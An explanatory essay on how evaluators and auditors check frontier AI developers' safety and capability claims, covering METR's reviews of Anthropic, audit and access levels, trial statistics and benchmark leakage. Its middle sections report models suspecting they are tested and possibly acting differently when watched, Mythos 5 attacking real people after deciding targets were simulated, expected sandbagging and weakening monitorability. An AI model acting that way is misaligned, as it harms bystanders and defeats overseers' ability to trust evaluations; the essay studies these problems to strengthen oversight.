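# Verifying frontier AI developers' claims: the trade-offs with opacity, censorship and market power

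## What is checked, by whom, and what can go wrong

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They regularly make claims about how safe and capable their models are, which outsiders can rarely test. In 2026 the nonprofit METR gained access to Anthropic to measure how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before anyone else could read it. In a letter of 4 December to a UK parliamentary committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted on the company's behalf that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it "a trade-off". Publishing the evidence could help rival developers move faster, but withholding it means everyone else has to trust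 METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is only a limited improvement.

### Claims and checks

A safety claim is a developer's statement about the risk of a model or the strength of its protections. In 2025, for example, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models (roughly, the models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe) was very low but not negligible, and METR reviewed the argument. A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do, or about how fast a company's models are improving. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared that wording with the private version of the report.

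Safety claims often depend on capability claims. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do anything dangerous, in which case any error about its capabilities is also an error about its safety.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation and verification separately. Evaluation means testing a model or examining a company's practices to learn something about them, and it needs no prior claim. For example, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary in September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Verification means establishing whether a particular claim is true. METR did some of this with the "factor of 2" when its staff used figures in Anthropic's private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

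An audit is larger than either, a structured outside review that uses non-public information to verify claims and judge practices against a standard. METR's 2025 review of the sabotage claim is an early example. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report, METR asked for more non-public evidence and got it in writing and in conversation, and both sides revised their documents several times. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels (grades for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves), although they also write that auditing in their full sense does not exist yet. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR. METR used to refuse the label, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything".

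These terms only make sense if there is a definite claim to check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts that there usually is one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to spend less effort marking existing claims true or false and more on producing evidence, as scientists would, and publishing as much of it as they can. This seems right about loss of control, where the science is young, but it applies less to a figure like 1.97, which somebody can recompute.

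### Who does the checking

A company's own teams have the most information, including training records, unreleased models and internal debates about whether to release them. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on these teams alone. Developers do not fully understand how their systems will cause harm once in use, and a firm competing for market position also decides whether its own product is too risky to sell. Safety teams may be pressured to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even without pressure, close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts.

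Independent researchers usually get the same access as a customer, known as black-box access, which means they can send the model a prompt and read the answer. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of any kind had only this access as of December 2025. Researchers with only public access cannot examine a model that the company keeps for internal use, or a version with fewer guardrails that it gives to selected customers. They also cannot read the details of weapons-related risks that developers withhold to keep criminals from learning from them. But they have signed no confidentiality agreement, so no developer edits their findings.

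Nonprofit evaluators such as METR fall between these two, and their access varies widely between jobs. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report about two weeks apart. For the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it redacted nothing. The second review drew on a much deeper investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time evaluators inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, and took no payment. The evaluators held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use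 of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so METR could publish its conclusions but much less of the evidence behind them. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense, because deeper access exposes more of what a company does not want to publish.

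Deeper access for outside evaluators is becoming regular. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic keeps the right to require some redactions.

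Commercial auditors are newer to the field. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what such evaluators should be able to observe: models during training, decisions about building and deploying them, and employees. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information evaluators should get or how they should report their findings. Accenture's business is helping companies and governments deploy AI, so it knows how people use these systems but also has a stake in their use. Anthropic will pay for the work, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

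The main government institutes that check models are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. In some cases, developers have given them more than black-box access, including access to a model's written reasoning and to internal documents. Brundage and colleagues would still have private auditors do most of the auditing, under public oversight, because government agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists and to match the speed of the industry. They also want to avoid giving a single institution all the power over AI.

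A government institute also depends on companies choosing to submit their models. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give AISI its latest model, Mythos 5.1, for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the week before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, told a member of Parliament that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The British public has no reliable way of finding out which models he meant. When asked in January which developers gave AISI early access, another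 minister, Kanishka Narayan, had replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Developers do not always err in the same direction, so an evaluator cannot correct for their errors just by discounting every claim by some amount.

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to overstate capability, since customers pay for capable models and investors pay for the prospect of more capable ones. They can also inflate a claim without intending to deceive. Anthropic once reported a survey figure indicating that its Mythos model made employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised basic questions, such as what the survey had asked and how long people had spent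 answering. Redwood suggested that if Anthropic did not think the survey meant much, it should say so or leave such surveys out of its system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models. The figure may be sound, but readers who don't know how the question was worded can't tell whether it measures productivity or only reflects how employees felt.

Developers are just as tempted to overstate safety. Brundage and colleagues describe a problem of adverse selection, in which the market rewards sellers who skimp on quality because buyers cannot observe it. A developer that spends little on precautions can publish much the same assurances as one that spends heavily.

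Rules give developers a reason to understate their models' capabilities. Some US states now require developers to assess and report serious risks, and a developer has less to report if its models look weaker. Companies also set thresholds for themselves. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, includes one for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is therefore significant, because a figure just under two falls just short of the threshold.

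The private version of the August report was less firm than the public one. It gave Anthropic's central estimate as slightly below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's staff thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

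The evidence does not establish that this was a deliberate understatement. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI as his first concern, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to hide it. The measurement is also too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate for growth on one index of capability was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But a threshold turns an imprecise number into a yes or a no, so the company's choice of words matters when the number is close to the threshold.

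A developer can also understate a model's capabilities in good faith. Brundage and colleagues expect that as models become more capable, they will become more likely to deliberately underperform on tests. The developer would then report the low result without noticing the error.

### Three risks, with and without checking

Checking is supposed to fix these problems, but it can also do harm. The three harms that matter most here are opacity, censorship and market power, and each can result from checking or from the lack of it. Opacity is the public's inability to see the evidence behind a claim or a verdict. Censorship is the suppression of lawful information, speech or use by a government, or by a company under government pressure; whether a company's own refusals count is disputed. Market power is a firm's ability to set terms or exclude rivals without losing its customers.

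| Risk | How checking can cause it | How the absence of checking can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The evaluator sees the evidence in confidence, and the public gets a verdict it cannot examine | The developer publishes its conclusion and keeps the evidence |
| Censorship | A government that controls release can make its consent depend on a model refusing lawful requests | Nobody outside can tell whether a refusal reflects a real danger or quiet official pressure |
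| Market power | Audits cost money that large developers can spare and small ones may not have | Buyers cannot compare safety, so they stay with the names they know |

The Anthropic case illustrates both cells of the first row. The public made a real gain from METR's involvement, since it would otherwise have had nothing to compare with "not yet by a factor of 2". It learned that the true figure was probably around two, and that it could not see most of the best evidence. Checking by governments can be less transparent than this. Semafor reported that in September 2026 organizations from both left and right wrote to the Trump administration to ask for its AI security framework, which it had declined to make public.

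A secret framework also makes censorship harder to detect, because people who cannot read the conditions cannot tell whether any of them concern what a model may say. Governments can already restrict access to models, as the US government did in June 2026 when it placed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and cut off their foreign users. Without outside tests, governments would still have this power, but officials would have to rely on what the developer told them when using it.

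How audits affect market power depends largely on who has to take part. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies submit to audits, the responsible ones bear the cost and the others gain an advantage. Requiring audits of every company removes that advantage but may cost a small entrant more than it can afford. Redactions may also protect a company's market position. White's letter defends them on the ground that the missing information "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be a good reason for anyone worried about a race, but a company that simply wanted to stay ahead would also want to withhold the information. In the committee chair's reply of the same day, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) took the less charitable view that such reasoning adds to concerns about companies putting competition before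 public safety.

The choice is therefore better framed as who reads the full results than as how much to check. Brundage and colleagues would let a company publish a redacted audit while its board, and in some cases a regulator, reads the full version. A regulator who reads it can check whether the redactions hide a trade secret or a problem. If no regulator does, only the company and the evaluator can judge this, and the evaluator cannot share the answer publicly, however well the audit was done.

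## How evaluators check safety claims

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models, covering February to July. It concluded, among other things, that the risk from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" was low. This is the risk that models working on important systems, including Anthropic's own, will act against their developers' intentions. In October METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but they thought the report fell well short of showing it.

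### Breaking up the claim

Nobody can directly test a rating of "low" risk, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its rating with eight narrower claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the capacity to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Four are about the models' dispositions. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It considers severe hidden misalignment across all contexts very unlikely, and it rates the risk that somebody deliberately built misalignment into a model as low. Two are about safeguards, which Anthropic thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of these cases but are only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is both hidden and pervasive. The last is that the company's list of threats is good enough.

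Different safety claims need different kinds of checking. An evaluator can test what a model can do, and can check a safeguard by trying it out or reading the records of what it has caught. No test can show that a list of threats is complete, so the evaluator has to try to think of threats the company left out.

The evaluator also needs to know which models the claim covers. Anthropic's claim applies mainly to Mythos 5 and a model the report calls Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through all of the company's pre-deployment tests.

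Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component properly and then draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model can pass every test and still be dangerous if the company stores it carelessly.

### Getting access

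The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define appropriate access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time to work on it, then propose three access levels and match them to phrases in the Code.

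| Access level | What the evaluator gets | Phrase in the EU Code | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | "The state of the art" | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | "More innovative" processes | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

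Black-box access, the kind customers have, sometimes includes the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine all the internal computations and retrain the model.

More access mainly reduces false negatives, which are dangerous abilities that the evaluator misses. A commercial model's guardrails can hide its abilities, so an evaluator who sees only refusals learns little about them. Testing a version without refusals avoids this problem, and reading the model's written reasoning can help evaluators distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to. More access also reduces false alarms, because evaluators with more time and context can rerun a suspicious result before reporting it.

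Time is often the scarcest of the three. Charnock and colleagues found that the time outside evaluators had before a release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, and the UK's AISI each got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Deep access makes it easier to steal a model or work out how the company built it, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and reading rooms on the company's premises. They say less about how an evaluator should respond when a company cites security to avoid embarrassment.

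### How much a clean test shows

If an evaluator gives a model 300 chances to misbehave and it never does, the result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

If the model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%, which means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

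For a model that handles ten million requests a day, a 1% bound would still allow up to 100,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, the evaluator needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, these would take 50,000 hours of running time. Computers can run the trials in parallel, but somebody has to pay for them, and Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on how fast customers may query a model can prevent statistically significant results. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the evaluator needs some 470,000 trials to reach the same target.

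This assumes the trials are independent, and they often aren't. An evaluator might write 30 scenarios and reword each of them ten times. If the model treats all the rewordings alike, the evaluator has 30 trials instead of 300, and the bound is about 10%.

The arithmetic also depends on recognising every failure. Another AI model usually grades the transcripts, because there are too many for people to read. If the grader catches only half the failures, the bound doubles.

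The evaluator may also have tested a different system from the one people use. Developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues note that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every audit conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

Evaluators' most important assumption is that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Running more trials doesn't make this assumption safer, because if the model behaves differently in tests, even a million runs without a failure are evidence only of how it behaves there.

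### Models that suspect a test

There is now good evidence that models often suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. Then only the trials in which it suspects nothing are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. At a suspicion rate of 96%, 300 clean trials include just 12 of these, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 22% instead of 1%. Getting back to 1% would take about 7,500 clean trials. This is a pessimistic case, and the 96% rate does not show that Mythos 5.2 works this way. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, but an evaluator who sees only good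 behaviour has a hard time telling the two cases apart.

In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulated reruns of the situation. In these, the model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

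A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it thinks someone is grading it, or worse because it thinks no real person can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believed the setting was artificial, rather than excuse it as playing along with a game. This seems right, given that Mythos 5 believed a setting was artificial when the people in it were real. Good behaviour from a suspicious model deserves less weight, because there is no comparable reason to think it would carry over to real settings.

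Evaluators learn about a model's suspicions mostly by reading its written reasoning, a source that may be becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, tracks the properties that allow overseers to catch a model doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. If a later model voices suspicion less often, it may suspect less, or it may only be writing down less of its thinking.

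Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations in its August report, acknowledging that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026) had already raised the problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that such awareness might weaken the company's assessment of the model's alignment.

### Documents and interviews

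Tests can mislead, so evaluators also look for evidence about what happened outside them. Brundage and colleagues list training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

Interviews can reveal disagreements that a finished report obscures. The August report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. According to The Next Web, it disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the rating had been "very low" in the previous report. An outsider who read only the new rating would not know that well-informed people had argued over it.

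The company usually picks the documents that evaluators see, and it can leave things out by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had got into real outside systems, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

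The company seems to have acted in good faith throughout, but its first count was wrong. An evaluator working only from the first batch would have confirmed the wrong number. The company found the gap only because preparing the files for METR, an outside evaluator, made it look at them again, before METR had analysed anything.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR reviewed different parts of two Anthropic risk reports in May and October 2026. Both times it accepted the company's rating but criticised the argument.

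METR's May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. The reviewers used non-public material that Anthropic supplied for this review and some from an earlier one. Much of the company's case rested on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR thought the survey was very weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The reviewers also found that Anthropic had miscounted one missing answer as a "no".

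METR also had a more basic objection. Anthropic's argument was about AI taking over research entirely, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before reaching that point, which might also be dangerous. No amount of testing would have revealed this kind of gap in a list of threats.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of information that had come out since the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

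For the October review, which covered the misalignment claim, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report. Jurkovic and colleagues called the review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic's risk rating was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They agreed with the rating mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training.

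METR therefore relied mainly on one of the eight claims in the August report, the claim that the model's abilities were limited. Limited ability is a good reason to think that a model is safe today, but a poor reason to expect the next one to be safe, since developers are working as hard as they can to make models more capable. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that its models might already be better at acting covertly than it believes. In either case, the rating would have to rest on safeguards and alignment training, the parts of the argument METR relied on least.

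A headline such as "METR agrees risk is low" would be accurate and would still leave out most of what METR found.

### Grading the conclusion

Two audits can reach the same verdict but deserve very different amounts of confidence. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues are meant to show this difference by reflecting how much of the conclusion still depends on the company's word. Charnock's access levels, by contrast, describe what an evaluator receives.

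At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. METR's October review would reach AAL-1 at best, because it used a single company document. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the whole organisation, but must still take a good deal on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

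At AAL-3, the auditor makes fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 and examines the company's systems and processes more fully, but still cannot rule out a determined deception. Only AAL-4 would rule out the company deceiving the auditor about anything material.

Brundage and colleagues write that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the top level, an auditor would need to know that the model being tested is the one the company runs, that the logs are complete, and that the company has disclosed every important training run. At present an auditor has to trust the company on much of this. Cryptographic checks might eventually replace some of that trust, but Charnock and colleagues say that the tools need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations. There is also no accreditation scheme for frontier AI auditors, and the industry would need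 many more auditors. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend funding research into these verification methods and trying them out in pilot audits with the leading companies.

AAL-4 would protect an auditor from a dishonest company, but even that level would not solve the problem of test awareness. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, the results can mislead both an honest company and its auditor.

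### When the claim is too vague to verify

Ajeya Cotra thinks that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. She argues that companies' claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, she adds, so an auditor who confirmed every claim would still leave gaps. She also doubts that anyone can confidently put an upper limit on the risk for even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster.

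She proposes that outside investigators start with a hypothesis about risk, work out what would count as evidence for or against it, and find inventive ways to get that evidence. Her example is METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, published in August 2026 with an appendix on its methods. She thinks verification is valuable, but enforceable industry standards require a shared understanding of what companies currently do and how well it works, which she thinks does not exist yet.

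Brundage and colleagues make the case for auditors in a paper published eight months before Cotra's essay, so it does not answer her directly. Their auditors would judge a company's practices as well as its claims, against the company's own policies, regulations and industry best practice. They could also choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, so they would still have plenty to assess if a claim were vague. Brundage and colleagues also argue that publishing evidence can never be enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

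This answers part of the objection. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own written policy, even if the science is young. Checking whether it follows best practice is harder, because someone first has to find out what works, which is the research Cotra is asking for. The dispute inside Anthropic over its misalignment rating also supports her. If senior people at the company could not agree on whether the risk had risen above "very low", an outsider can hardly certify a rating of "low".

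METR's May review uses both approaches. Finding the miscounted answer was straightforward verification, but METR accepted the rating partly because of its own tests of the model, which is closer to what Cotra has in mind.

Developers could make their claims easier to check by wording them specifically enough to be proved false, instead of using phrases such as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If a company claimed that a model attempts a specified kind of sabotage in fewer than 1% of runs on a specified set of tasks, an evaluator would know to plan for at least 300 trials and what to argue about afterwards.

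## How outsiders check capability claims

Capability claims are usually more specific than safety claims, because developers often state them as scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, included about forty scores, many of which anyone with an account could try to reproduce. But a score depends on many choices besides the model, and the developer often makes them.

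### What goes into a score

A tester gives the model its tasks through software called a harness, which controls what tools the model can use and what it remembers between steps. The tester also limits how much computation the model may use, and a grader, usually a program, marks the answers. FrontierMath, for example, is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can use up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem and must submit a small program that returns the answer. The model gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

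The harness alone can substantially change a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Both figures are legitimate, because the standard harness puts every company's model under the same conditions and the other shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's own features switched on. OpenAI's announcement led with 99.9% and mentioned the changed settings in a footnote. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

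Scores also depend on the effort setting. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. OpenAI's table gives the best score "at any effort" for each benchmark, so a customer who uses only one setting may not get all of those results.

A tester can also run the model several times and count a problem as solved if any run succeeds. If each run is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 10% chance per run therefore has a 65% chance over ten runs. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in one run (13%), but eight (17%) when Epoch counted two runs. Counting several runs is fine if the tester discloses it, and the resulting score may be more useful to someone who can easily check the answers. It is misleading when one company's score from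 ten runs appears next to another's score from a single run.

AI's recent successes on open mathematical problems are similarly hard to assess because developers announce the solutions but often not the failures, the cost or the human help. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set the test conditions in advance. They gave each model 68 open problems, with $300 per problem and no human guidance, and accepted only proofs that a computer could check. Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. Models have solved famous problems outside this test, so the result is weak evidence of what they can do with more money. But it provides a success rate at a known price, which a list of announced solutions cannot.

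### Leaked questions

A model that was trained on a test's questions and answers can score highly from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a simple way to catch this. The researchers gave four open-weight base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the answers, and in one case reproduced a typo. Across the experiment, it recited 96% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. When the researchers marked every recited item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This rule is harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of those items anyway.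 But DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points under the same rule, so developers can evidently avoid most of the problem.

The researchers could run this experiment because anyone can download these models. Developers of closed models rarely offer a base model, so outsiders rely on less direct methods, such as writing new questions. OpenAI did this itself when testing Astra's hacking abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that these older vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a version from the previous three months' vulnerabilities, and Astra scored 39%. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder, so leaked answers may not explain the whole drop. Still, 39% seems a better guide than 100% to how Astra would do on vulnerabilities that weren't in its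 training data.

### A leaderboard that gave some companies more tries

Chatbot Arena, a public website, was meant to avoid stale questions by letting users type whatever they like. Users read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models using the Bradley–Terry model, in which each AI model *i* has a strength π*ᵢ* and beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). It estimates the strengths from the votes and converts them into points, so that a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

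*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected several thousand random battles from the site to find models that companies were testing under false names. They found 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release and ten from Google, but none from academic labs. A company could try many variants and publish only the best score.

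Choosing the highest-scoring of several variants helps a company even if they are all equally good. Suppose each score has a random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the higher of two scores will be about 0.6σ above the true value, the highest of ten about 1.5σ and the highest of 27 about 2σ. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the real site. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models from other developers ranked between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way, which makes σ about 10, so the highest score among 27 identical variants would be about 20 points too high on average.

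They also found that a few companies received most of the data from the site.

| Provider or group | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models combined | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models combined | 8.9% |

The data is valuable because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much training on such prompts helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from Arena. On a test made from Arena questions, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of contests against a Llama model, respectively. Their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed and if anything fell slightly.

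A leaderboard can therefore favour dominant companies without anyone intending it. A company with many strong models appears in more battles, sees more of the questions and can tune its next model to them. A higher rank then brings publicity and customers. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of all battles, while no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3%.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, under a policy it published in March 2024. It also said that large labs submit more models because they build more, and that the site shows the best models more often because users prefer them. LMArena estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this boost shrinks towards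 zero as new votes come in. It also objected that the training experiment used an AI judge and 500 fixed questions instead of real voters.

LMArena complained that the study put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the real figure was 40.9%. But the two open groups in the published paper add up to 38.6%, only 2.3 percentage points below LMArena's figure. LMArena also pointed out, correctly, that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. A company that is allowed to hide the lower score still benefits from that noise.

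LMArena is probably right that luck adds little once enough new votes arrive. The paper's larger estimates come from a simulation whose results depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ, and the paper gives both 100 points for ten variants and 50 points for twenty. If the variants do differ, private testing helps a company find a better model, which LMArena considers a good thing. But "better" here means preferred by Arena's voters, and a rival that submits one model doesn't get the same chance to learn what those voters like.

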